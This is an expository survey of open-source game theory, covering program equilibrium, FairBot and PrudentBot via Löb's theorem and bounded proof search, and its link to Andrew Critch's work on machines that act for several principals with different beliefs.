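# From open-source game theory to multi-principal delegation in the work of former MIRI researchers

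## The problem, the basic concepts and the researchers

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Multi-principal delegation arises when several principals, the people or institutions on whose behalf AI systems act, hand over decisions and are affected by one another's choices. The principals may have different goals and beliefs. The two subjects share some history. In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, hosted a workshop where a few researchers worked out how programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts they won't. Andrew Critch, a mathematician from the same circle, later asked how a single machine should serve two people who disagree, and then studied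 delegation from many people to many AI systems.

The question that joins the two subjects is what a theory of programs that read each other's code offers people who must share control of AI systems. The answer depends largely on how far the theory's assumptions hold outside it. In the theory, each player sees the other's complete, unaltered code and can take as long as it needs to analyse it. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) ended their account of the workshop's result by cautioning that nothing follows directly for human beings, whose ability to read each other only slightly resembles reading source code. They thought governments and corporations might come closer, but did not consider it straightforward to apply the theorems to such organisations either.

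Two years later, Critch (2016) instead stressed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that assuming access to an opponent's source code is extreme for two people but trivial for computer systems, and that building systems that reason about themselves and others in order to collaborate or negotiate may be profitable. Critch compared this research to Thomas Schelling's early work on nuclear deterrence, which also started from very simple games.

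### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The simple game here is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Critch uses the payoffs below, with player 1's number first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players meet only once (the game is "one-shot"), so neither can reward or punish the other later. The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player wants each outcome and already include everything the player cares about, such as reputation or concern for the other side. A player who switches from C to D gains 1 unit of utility and reduces the other's by 2.

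A player who is unsure what the other will do can compare the expected utility of each action, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2*p*, and defecting has 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever *p* is. Beliefs don't affect the comparison in this particular game, but they matter a great deal when two principals share a machine.

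The same reasoning holds for player 2, so both defect and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would get 2 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are, but a Pareto-optimal outcome can still be grossly unfair. In one of them, player 1 gets nothing and player 2 gets 3, and any change would leave player 2 worse off.

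A machine that serves several principals is judged by its policy, a plan for what it will do in every situation it may meet. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal evaluates the policies by its own beliefs. Two principals may both welcome the same policy because they expect different things to happen.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the fuller account of the 2013 result, begins from an old argument that rational players should cooperate. Anatol Rapoport held in the 1960s that if two players know each other to be rational, each can infer that the other, in the same position, will reach the same answer. The only possible payoffs are then 2 each or 1 each, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Decision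 theorists have mostly resisted the argument, in particular the idea that having similar minds is enough to justify cooperation. Nothing in the game assures either player that the other reasons the same way.

A player who could inspect the other's reasoning would not need to assume that they both reason alike. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore modelled players as Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange encodings of their programs before play. He still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

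### Programs that read programs

In an open-source game, each player is a program that can read the other players' source code before acting. Each program is submitted by a principal, the person whose interests are at stake. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had in mind software agents that act for users, such as the automatic bidders on eBay. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program has one principal.

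An agent may normally fail to serve its principal's interests. This cannot happen in Tennenholtz's model, because the program does what its text specifies and the payoffs go to the programmer. Each program in the model also acts for only one programmer.

His central definition takes the Nash equilibrium up one level. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ be the submitted programs and *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) the expected utility of player *i* when a computer runs them all. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player *i* has another program *p*′ᵢ for which

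*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*′ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ) > *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

In other words, no player gains by replacing its own program with another. Critch's wording is slightly stricter and requires any replacement to lower the player's payoff. To keep the larger game well defined, Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, so that every program halts, and gives a very low payoff to any player who submits a faulty program.

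In the best-known program equilibrium, each program cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This works because a computer program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file that can be read and compared. Tennenholtz took this point from John von Neumann's early description of the stored-program computer. Each program has to refer to its own text, which programmers can arrange with a standard technique called quining.

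Suppose both players submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 2 submits any other program, the texts differ and player 1's program defects, so player 2 gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Player 2 therefore has no reason to deviate, and the same goes for player 1. The two programs cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with no change to the payoffs. The program is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

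The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Barasz and his co-authors credit R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with the same solution, a program they call CliqueBot and Critch calls IsMeBot. However, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium* that Howard presented a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when given a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. Only a small change is needed to make that program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the definition of equilibrium among submitted programs is Tennenholtz's.

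Tennenholtz also proved the more general theorem that any combination of strategies, including random ones, is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the highest payoff they can secure when all the others try to minimize it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since the worst an opponent can do is defect. The proof extends the copying trick. All players submit the same program text, which assigns a strategy to each of them, and if anyone submits a different text, the other programs hold that player down to the threat point.

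This allows many outcomes besides fair cooperation. For example, a program text can have player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate only half the time. Player 1 then expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, and player 2 expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1, so this lopsided arrangement is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form one. Reading code can thus let principals enforce a deal, but they still have to bargain over which one.

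The copy-recognising program has a more immediate flaw. It compares texts character by character, so even a difference that has no effect on what the program does prevents a match. If player 2 adds a comment, a note for human readers, to their copy, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Critch notes that a version in C++ and a version in Python would defect against each other for the same reason. Howard wrote the original program in BASIC, while McAfee used a formula from the mathematical theory of computation, and LaVictoire and colleagues observe that these two would also defect against each other if run on a suitable interpreter.

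The players could draw up a list of acceptable programs, but then two programs can cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other, and most of the reasoning happens outside the game. That is a demanding requirement for principals who build their systems separately, which is the case of practical interest. A program could instead run the opponent's program to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end. The researchers at MIRI's workshop avoided both problems with programs that look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

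### The researchers

Six people wrote the 2014 paper: Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the version for a 2014 conference workshop, only Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, listed MIRI as their affiliation. LaVictoire was at the software company Quixey, Herreshoff at Google, Barasz at the Swiss firm Nilcons and Christiano in the computer science department at UC Berkeley. Fallenstein had only just joined MIRI; MIRI (2014) announced the appointment in March of that year.

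LaVictoire joined MIRI in March 2015, according to its *Final fundraiser day* (2015). The same page lists Barasz as a new hire, but according to a later note there, he deferred his start to 2016. MIRI (2017) reported that Herreshoff left Google to join the institute in April 2017.

When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board, it said that he had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then worked on AI testing for the US government. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (November 2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center.

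Critch was not one of the six, but they thanked him for comments. He had finished a doctorate in mathematics at UC Berkeley in 2013, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches decision-making, and worked as an algorithmic stock trader. He joined MIRI on 1 September 2015, and MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) described him as the institute's fifth research fellow.

Critch next worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley. Its launch notice, CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 29 August 2016. Sources differ on when he moved. His website lists MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and CHAI from 2017, full-time until 2021 and about one day a week since 2022. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced his post as CHAI's first research scientist and added that he had previously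 been on leave from MIRI to help launch the centre. The leave probably accounts for the difference.

His subject had begun to shift before then. MIRI (2017) listed *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* among its new research in its February 2017 newsletter. In that paper, Critch (2017) imagines two people with different beliefs and different utilities who build one machine to act for both. So the work on several principals started at MIRI, and the work on open-source games continued at CHAI. Critch's website lists open-source games as a research topic at both institutions, but lists joint ownership of AI systems and societal-scale risks only for CHAI.

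Critch wrote most of the published work leading from open-source game theory to multi-principal delegation, with collaborators most of whom never worked at MIRI. Nishant Desai, then at CHAI, developed the problem of the shared machine further with Critch and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who led the centre, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Michael Dennis, a later co-author, was Russell's doctoral student there and has since moved to Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Michael Dennis*. David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 study of delegation with Critch, is a deep-learning researcher. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal with an affiliation to CHAI. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's extinction scenarios of 2021, finished a Berkeley doctorate in machine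 ethics and epistemology that spring and left for Cornell Tech, as CHAI (2021) reported. He now runs the company Hortus AI, according to New America's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*.

MIRI's researchers did not generally move from its kind of theory to the problems of shared control. The institute kept an Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of rational agents, until the end of June 2024, when the team left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that they left because Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one member, Abram Demski (2024), wrote that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and asked readers to fund the research directly.

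## 2013 to 2019: programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

When two programs each simulate the other, neither ever reaches an answer. One solution is for each program to ignore its opponent with some small probability and just answer, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) used this rule for agents that learn.

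The researchers at MIRI's 2013 workshop replaced simulation with proof, which can establish what a program will do without running it. For example, one can prove, without testing any inputs, that a program that doubles whole numbers always returns an even number. A proof can also establish, without simulating the opponent's search, that the opponent will cooperate if it finds a certain proof, so the chain of simulations never starts.

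### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. PA is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express claims about programs and proofs because both are texts, which can be encoded as numbers. Barasz and colleagues put no limit on the length of the proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues described the programs as consulting an oracle, an imaginary device that tells them whether a proof exists.

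FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and soundness guarantees that the opponent then does. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because the proof is trivial. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because no such proof exists.

A match between two FairBots is harder to predict. Each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so it looks as if they could both cooperate or both defect without contradiction. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Write □P for "PA proves P" and → for "if … then". The theorem is then:

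If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves the formula □P → P only when it also proves P itself. This may be surprising, because the formula states only that P is true if PA proves it. When P is "0 = 1", the formula amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, because a consistent system never proves 0 = 1. If PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

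The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces this line of research to 1952, when the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a system proves a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a sentence, because it is true exactly when PA proves it.

Löb's proof is short:

1. Suppose PA proves □P → P.
2. Let L be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "□L → P". Logicians can construct such a sentence by a technique similar to the one that lets a program refer to its own text.
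3. If PA proves L, it also proves □L → P. PA can establish this fact about itself, so it proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that PA can describe, so PA also proves □L → □□L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give □L → □P. With step 1, this gives □L → P.
6. But "□L → P" is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
7. PA can verify that proof, so it proves □L. With step 5, it proves P.

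To see how the theorem applies to differently written programs, take two versions of FairBot. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. The symbol ∧ means "and". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A. Both follow from the programs' code: FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A, and FairBot₁ cooperates if PA proves B.
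2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can derive each part from it.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it needs, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who replaces FairBot with another program still gets at most 2, because the remaining FairBot cooperates only with a program that cooperates back. The two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense.

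Two FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs by a stray comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The programs can even use different proof systems. Barasz and his co-authors require only that the systems share a core to which Löb's theorem applies, that each system prove everything the core proves, and that the core prove this about both systems.

Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof that two FairBots cooperate to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich. Slepnev had posted an early version online in 2010 as *AI cooperation in practice*, after studying the subject for four days. The post describes two programs that each search for a proof that both will give the same answer, and cooperate if they find one. FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Slepnev called his proof tentative and noted in the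 comments that it was almost an exact replica of the proof of Löb's theorem.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. The 2014 paper treats this as a mistake rather than generosity, and gives the example of a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by going out and infecting friends. CooperateBot's move does not depend on any prediction of its opponent's move, so it gives the opponent no reason to cooperate.

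Christiano devised a program that handles this case near the end of the April 2013 workshop, according to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result. The program, PrudentBot, cooperates if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. The DefectBot condition excludes opponents that cooperate no matter what, such as CooperateBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

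The DefectBot condition needs the stronger system because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects in that match because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that PA does not prove some statement would also establish that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom and can therefore prove that FairBot defects.

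The same goes for PrudentBot's own match against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both conditions, it would never find a proof that a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, so the two would defect against each other. A system stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

The authors proved that a simpler design, without the clumsy-looking reference to a third program, would not work. Suppose a program bases its move only on what PA proves about the opponent's behaviour towards that program itself. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

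### Calculating a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and his co-authors call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts against it or against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot, which recognises copies of itself, is not a modal agent because it can respond differently to two programs that behave identically but have different source code.

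Provability logic, a branch of logic with □ as a basic symbol, makes it possible to calculate how two modal agents will act. *A primer on provability logic* sets out the facts this relies on. Provability logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. In a match, each program's move is defined in terms of the other's, but such circular definitions have exactly one solution, which a computer can find. The calculation can in principle take very long, but Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program fast enough to check every example in the paper.

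Another method, which can be done by hand, uses a sequence of imaginary situations, or "possible worlds", numbered as levels 0, 1, 2 and so on.

A statement □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □P is true there, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applies the method to a later result called Payor's lemma and compares each possible world to a row in a truth table.

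Above some level, each program's move stops changing, and that is the move the program actually makes. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains why the moves must settle. Once P is false at some level, □P is false at every level above it, so □P can change only once, from true to false. A modal agent's move depends on a finite number of such statements.

PrudentBot's DefectBot condition uses PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. PA counts as inconsistent only at level 0, so this condition depends only on levels from 1 up that are below the current one. The table shows the move of the program named first.

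| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | Defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot with PA in both conditions, against itself | C | D | D | D | Defect |

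When FairBot plays against FairBot, each program cooperates at a level if the other cooperates at every lower level. Both cooperate at level 0 because there are no lower levels to check, so both cooperate at level 1, then at level 2, and so on.

**FairBot against DefectBot.** FairBot cooperates at level 0, again because there is nothing to check. It defects at level 1 and every higher level because DefectBot defects at level 0.

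**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot always cooperates with PrudentBot, so only the DefectBot condition matters. That condition ignores level 0, so at levels 0 and 1 there are no lower levels to check and it holds automatically. From level 2 on, the condition covers level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails and PrudentBot defects.

**PrudentBot against FairBot.** In the second row of the table, FairBot defects against DefectBot at every level except 0, which the DefectBot condition ignores. The condition therefore holds at every level, so each program cooperates if the other does at every lower level, as in a match between two FairBots.

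The last row shows how the program fails with the weaker proof system. The altered program cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where every provability statement is true. Its DefectBot condition no longer excludes level 0, so this cooperation makes the condition fail at level 1, and the program defects against its own copy.

### The search for a best program

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, which raises the question of whether some program is best overall. According to MIRI, Slepnev had pressed LaVictoire for such a result in 2012. LaVictoire proposed a definition of optimality that September and found in October that his program at the time, Masquerade, did not satisfy it. The 2014 paper does not give a satisfactory definition either.

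No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. The difficulty remains when only modal agents compete, because whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, some other modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

TrollBot, a simple example, cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but not with FairBot or PrudentBot. Arbital's *Modal combat* concludes that no program can obtain TrollBot's cooperation while defecting against DefectBot. Against TrollBot, an unexploitable program must therefore do worse than CooperateBot, which any program can exploit.

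Slow opponents cause a different problem. The paper defines a family of programs called WaitFairBot, each with a number K. In terms of the levels above, WaitFairBot defects from level 0 to level K, then cooperates if the opponent has cooperated from level K onwards. Up to level K it behaves exactly like DefectBot. If K is large enough, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have settled on defection by then, so the two never cooperate. A larger program can wait longer, but a WaitFairBot with a large enough K will outlast it. The paper only sketches the proof of this result, because the full version had grown out of proportion to its importance.

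Comparing modal agents only with each other can also miss a serious weakness. JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Modal agents cannot distinguish JustBot from FairBot, so none of them can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares source text can cooperate with FairBot's exact code and defect against everything else, including JustBot, which then cooperates and gets 0.

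The authors thought PrudentBot was good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody would expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they could not turn this judgement into a theorem. In a later unsigned comment on Arbital's page, the writer doubted that any deeply useful form of optimality exists for modal agents. The writer had moved on to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Without an optimal program, a principal choosing which program to submit must still guess what the other principals will submit.

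### Programs with limited time and memory

The programs described so far search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. The 2014 paper asserted that versions with a length limit would behave the same way if the limits were large enough, because logicians already knew bounded variants of Löb's theorem. Slepnev had tried to work out the details in a 2012 draft, *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, which states a bounded version of the theorem but leaves the proof blank. A reader pointed out that the proof lengths might grow faster than Slepnev assumed.

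Critch gave a proof in the 2016 paper, and a revised version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. He measured the length of a proof in characters. The program FairBotₖ searches all proofs of up to *k* characters and cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The program always finishes because there are only finitely many texts of that length.

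Critch reported that everyone he asked first guessed that two copies of FairBotₖ would defect against each other. The guess is reasonable. A proof that followed the opponent's search step by step would have to cover every text of up to *k* characters, far too many for the proof to fit into *k* characters. It therefore seems that both programs would fail to find a short enough proof and would defect.

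They cooperate when *k* is large enough. The reason is Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem, which is about a whole series of statements *p*[*k*], one for each number *k*. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *f* be a computable function that increases with *k*. If *f* grows fast enough, the theorem is:

If the proof system proves that □_*f*(*k*) *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*] for every *k* above some number, then it proves *p*[*k*] for every *k* above some possibly larger number.

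The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem given earlier, with a length limit on every □. Each step adds some characters, partly to write down the number *k* and partly to verify other proofs. Writing *k* takes few characters because the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of *k* (one million has seven digits). A single general argument, applied to a particular *k*, therefore gives a proof much shorter than *k* characters. The function *f* has to grow faster than the added length. The growth rate required depends on how efficiently the system can verify its own proofs, but *f* must at least grow faster than the logarithm.

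For two copies of FairBotₖ, let *p*[*k*] be the statement that they cooperate. By definition, they cooperate if there is a proof of *p*[*k*] with at most *k* characters. So *f*(*k*) is *k*, which grows much faster than the logarithm, and the theorem applies if the proof system is reasonably efficient. The proof that each program finds does not trace the steps of the other's search.

Critch then extended the result to programs that may have little in common. A longer opponent takes more characters to reason about, so he let the search limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. Take a function *G* that increases with length. A program A with search parameter *k* is *G*-fair if it meets this condition:

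A cooperates with any opponent whose cooperation with A can be proved in at most *k* + *G*(length of the opponent's code) characters.

The cooperation theorem requires *G* to grow fast enough to allow for the extra work of reasoning about longer programs. Then for any two *G*-fair programs, there is a threshold such that they cooperate whenever both search parameters are above it. The parameters can differ, and the programs need not share any code.

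*G*-fairness requires a program to cooperate under certain conditions but never requires it to defect. CooperateBot is trivially *G*-fair, so a *G*-fair program can be exploitable. FairBotₖ can't be exploited because it defects whenever it fails to find a proof. PrudentBot is not *G*-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot provably cooperates. Critch's theorem therefore does not cover a version of PrudentBot with limited resources.

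### How far the assumptions hold

These results assume that each program can read the other's code, that the proof systems are sound and compatible, that the payoffs are known, and that the programs have enough computing power to find the proofs. An obvious objection is that real agents meet none of these conditions. LaVictoire and colleagues conceded that access to source code would be unusual even among artificial agents, but defended it as a limiting case to start from. Critch's comparison with Schelling is a similar reply, since very simple games helped people think about nuclear deterrence even though no real conflict matched them.

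The reply gives a good reason to study a simplified model, but it does not show that the model's results still hold when the assumptions are only approximately true. Whether they do depends on the assumption.

#### Readable code

Proof-based cooperation can fail completely when only a small part of the code is hidden. If FairBot can read all of its opponent's code except one line, and that line might change the opponent's final move, FairBot cannot prove that the opponent cooperates. It therefore defects, which keeps it safe but prevents mutual cooperation. Reading the code also doesn't help if the opponent's principal can show one program and run another.

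*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* objects that full transparency is often unrealistic, whereas partial transparency is common, and that agents find it hard to learn to cooperate even when they are fully transparent to each other. For machine-learning systems, transparency would mean access to the weights, the numbers learned in training. A proof about such a system's behaviour would have to deal with those numbers as well as the ordinary code that runs it. People cannot offer their source code, which matters when Critch and Krueger later use the theorem to consider the position of humans among machines.

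#### Sound and compatible proof systems

The programs can use very different proof systems and still cooperate. Barasz and his co-authors give the example of two FairBots whose systems contradict each other. One uses PA+1, which includes the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They cooperate because the proof uses only PA, which both systems contain.

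Two principals can disagree about a good deal of mathematics and still have programs that cooperate, but a principal whose proof system contains a falsehood can lose the protection that makes FairBot attractive. For example, an opponent might cooperate if and only if PA proves that 0 = 1. PA does not prove this, so the opponent defects. But the FairBot whose system includes the false axiom proves that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

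#### Enough computation

Critch's theorem guarantees that a large enough limit on proof length exists, but searching up to that limit can take impractically long because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. In the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev guessed that the proof his programs needed would have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Another commenter estimated that a home computer could handle a length of about 50, a worldwide computing effort about 100, and a computer the size of the universe about 500.

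A program can use shortcuts to find the proof sooner. The opponent only has to verify that the program will run a full search if the shortcuts fail, not that the shortcuts work. But against an opponent that always defects, there is no proof to find, so the program has to complete the full search before it can defect.

A comment on the *AI cooperation in practice* post suggests a better remedy, in which the programs give each other the proofs so that each only has to check one. Checking a proof is far easier than finding it, and the principals could find the proofs in advance. But they would have to prepare for the exchange, which brings back some of the coordination that FairBot was meant to make unnecessary.

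People who write programs for such contests have used cruder methods. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament organised through Manifold. Many entrants' programs cooperated if the opponent's code contained a piece of text that stood for a promise to cooperate. Filan thought this didn't quite make sense on reflection, since the text alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, but that such simple tricks can be better than nothing when a program has little computing power.

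#### Known payoffs

FairBot's code refers only to the moves C and D, not to the payoffs, so its usefulness depends on both principals agreeing that C is the move they want from each other. They clearly do in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but a small change to the payoffs makes this less clear.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots still cooperate and get 2 each. But if a fair coin decided which player exploited the other, each would expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Mutual cooperation is therefore still a program equilibrium but no longer Pareto-optimal. The post proves that there is an equilibrium in which each player expects 5, but only if both choose at random from an infinite sequence of increasingly complex modal agents.

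Other games have no equilibrium among ordinary modal agents. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents that one player might submit, the other can write an agent that beats them all. This is because modal agents cannot make random moves. The post shows that an equilibrium always exists once they can.

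Allowing random moves does not help when the players disagree about how to share a gain. The same post describes three pirates who divide ten gold coins and lose them all unless at least two propose the same division. Whatever division they settle on, some pair could get more by excluding the third. Barasz and colleagues had already listed this kind of problem as open. They wrote that in games with several reasonable outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a bargaining problem and no guidance on how to solve it.

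## 2017 to 2018: one machine for several principals with different beliefs

In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, Critch studied the bargaining problem that proof-based programs leave unsolved, but with one machine instead of two programs. Two principals are considering whether to build or buy a machine that will act for both of them, and they must agree on its policy before it starts.

### Why rivals might share a machine

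Critch gives the examples of a couple who give their domestic robot conflicting commands and two nations, which may be allies or adversaries, that consider deploying an extremely powerful AI system together. If the couple can't agree on how a shared robot should behave, they may each get their own, and the robots then act on the conflicting commands. Nations that can't agree may race to build competing military systems, which leaves each less time to make its own system safe.

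The question of whose values a shared machine should serve therefore matters only if each principal would rather have the machine than walk away. A principal's disagreement point, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), is what it gets if negotiation fails. Critch wanted to make shared machines attractive enough that principals would prefer them to their BATNAs, and to make the bargaining simple enough that principals wouldn't give up on it.

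MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2017), argued that rival developers already have strong reasons to collaborate, because whose values a superintelligent system serves matters far less than whether it is aligned with anyone's values at all. But developers disagree about how hard alignment is, so they don't all see racing as self-defeating. MIRI hoped for formal methods of finding policies that each side prefers to either a simple compromise or a race.

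In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch explained why such a policy should be Pareto-optimal. Negotiators rarely know exactly how good the other side's alternative is. If they settle on a plan that they could improve for one side without making it worse for the other, that side may find the plan slightly worse than its alternative and leave, even though a better plan was available. For Critch, then, Pareto-optimality is mainly a way to make agreement more likely.

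### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The obvious way to serve two principals is to add up their utilities. The machine would maximise the expected value of

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the principals' utility functions and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed weights. The principals would then only have to bargain over the weights.

The economist John Harsanyi gave this rule its best-known justification in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem in terms of lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has three conditions:

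- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which stands for what is better for the group, obeys them too.
- If a lottery A is at least as good as a lottery B for everyone, then A is at least as good overall. If A is also strictly better for someone, then it is strictly better overall.

Under these conditions, the overall ranking must order options by the sum of everyone's expected utilities, with a suitable scale for each person's utility function. Choosing a scale amounts to choosing a weight, since doubling *U*₁ has the same effect as doubling *w*₁.

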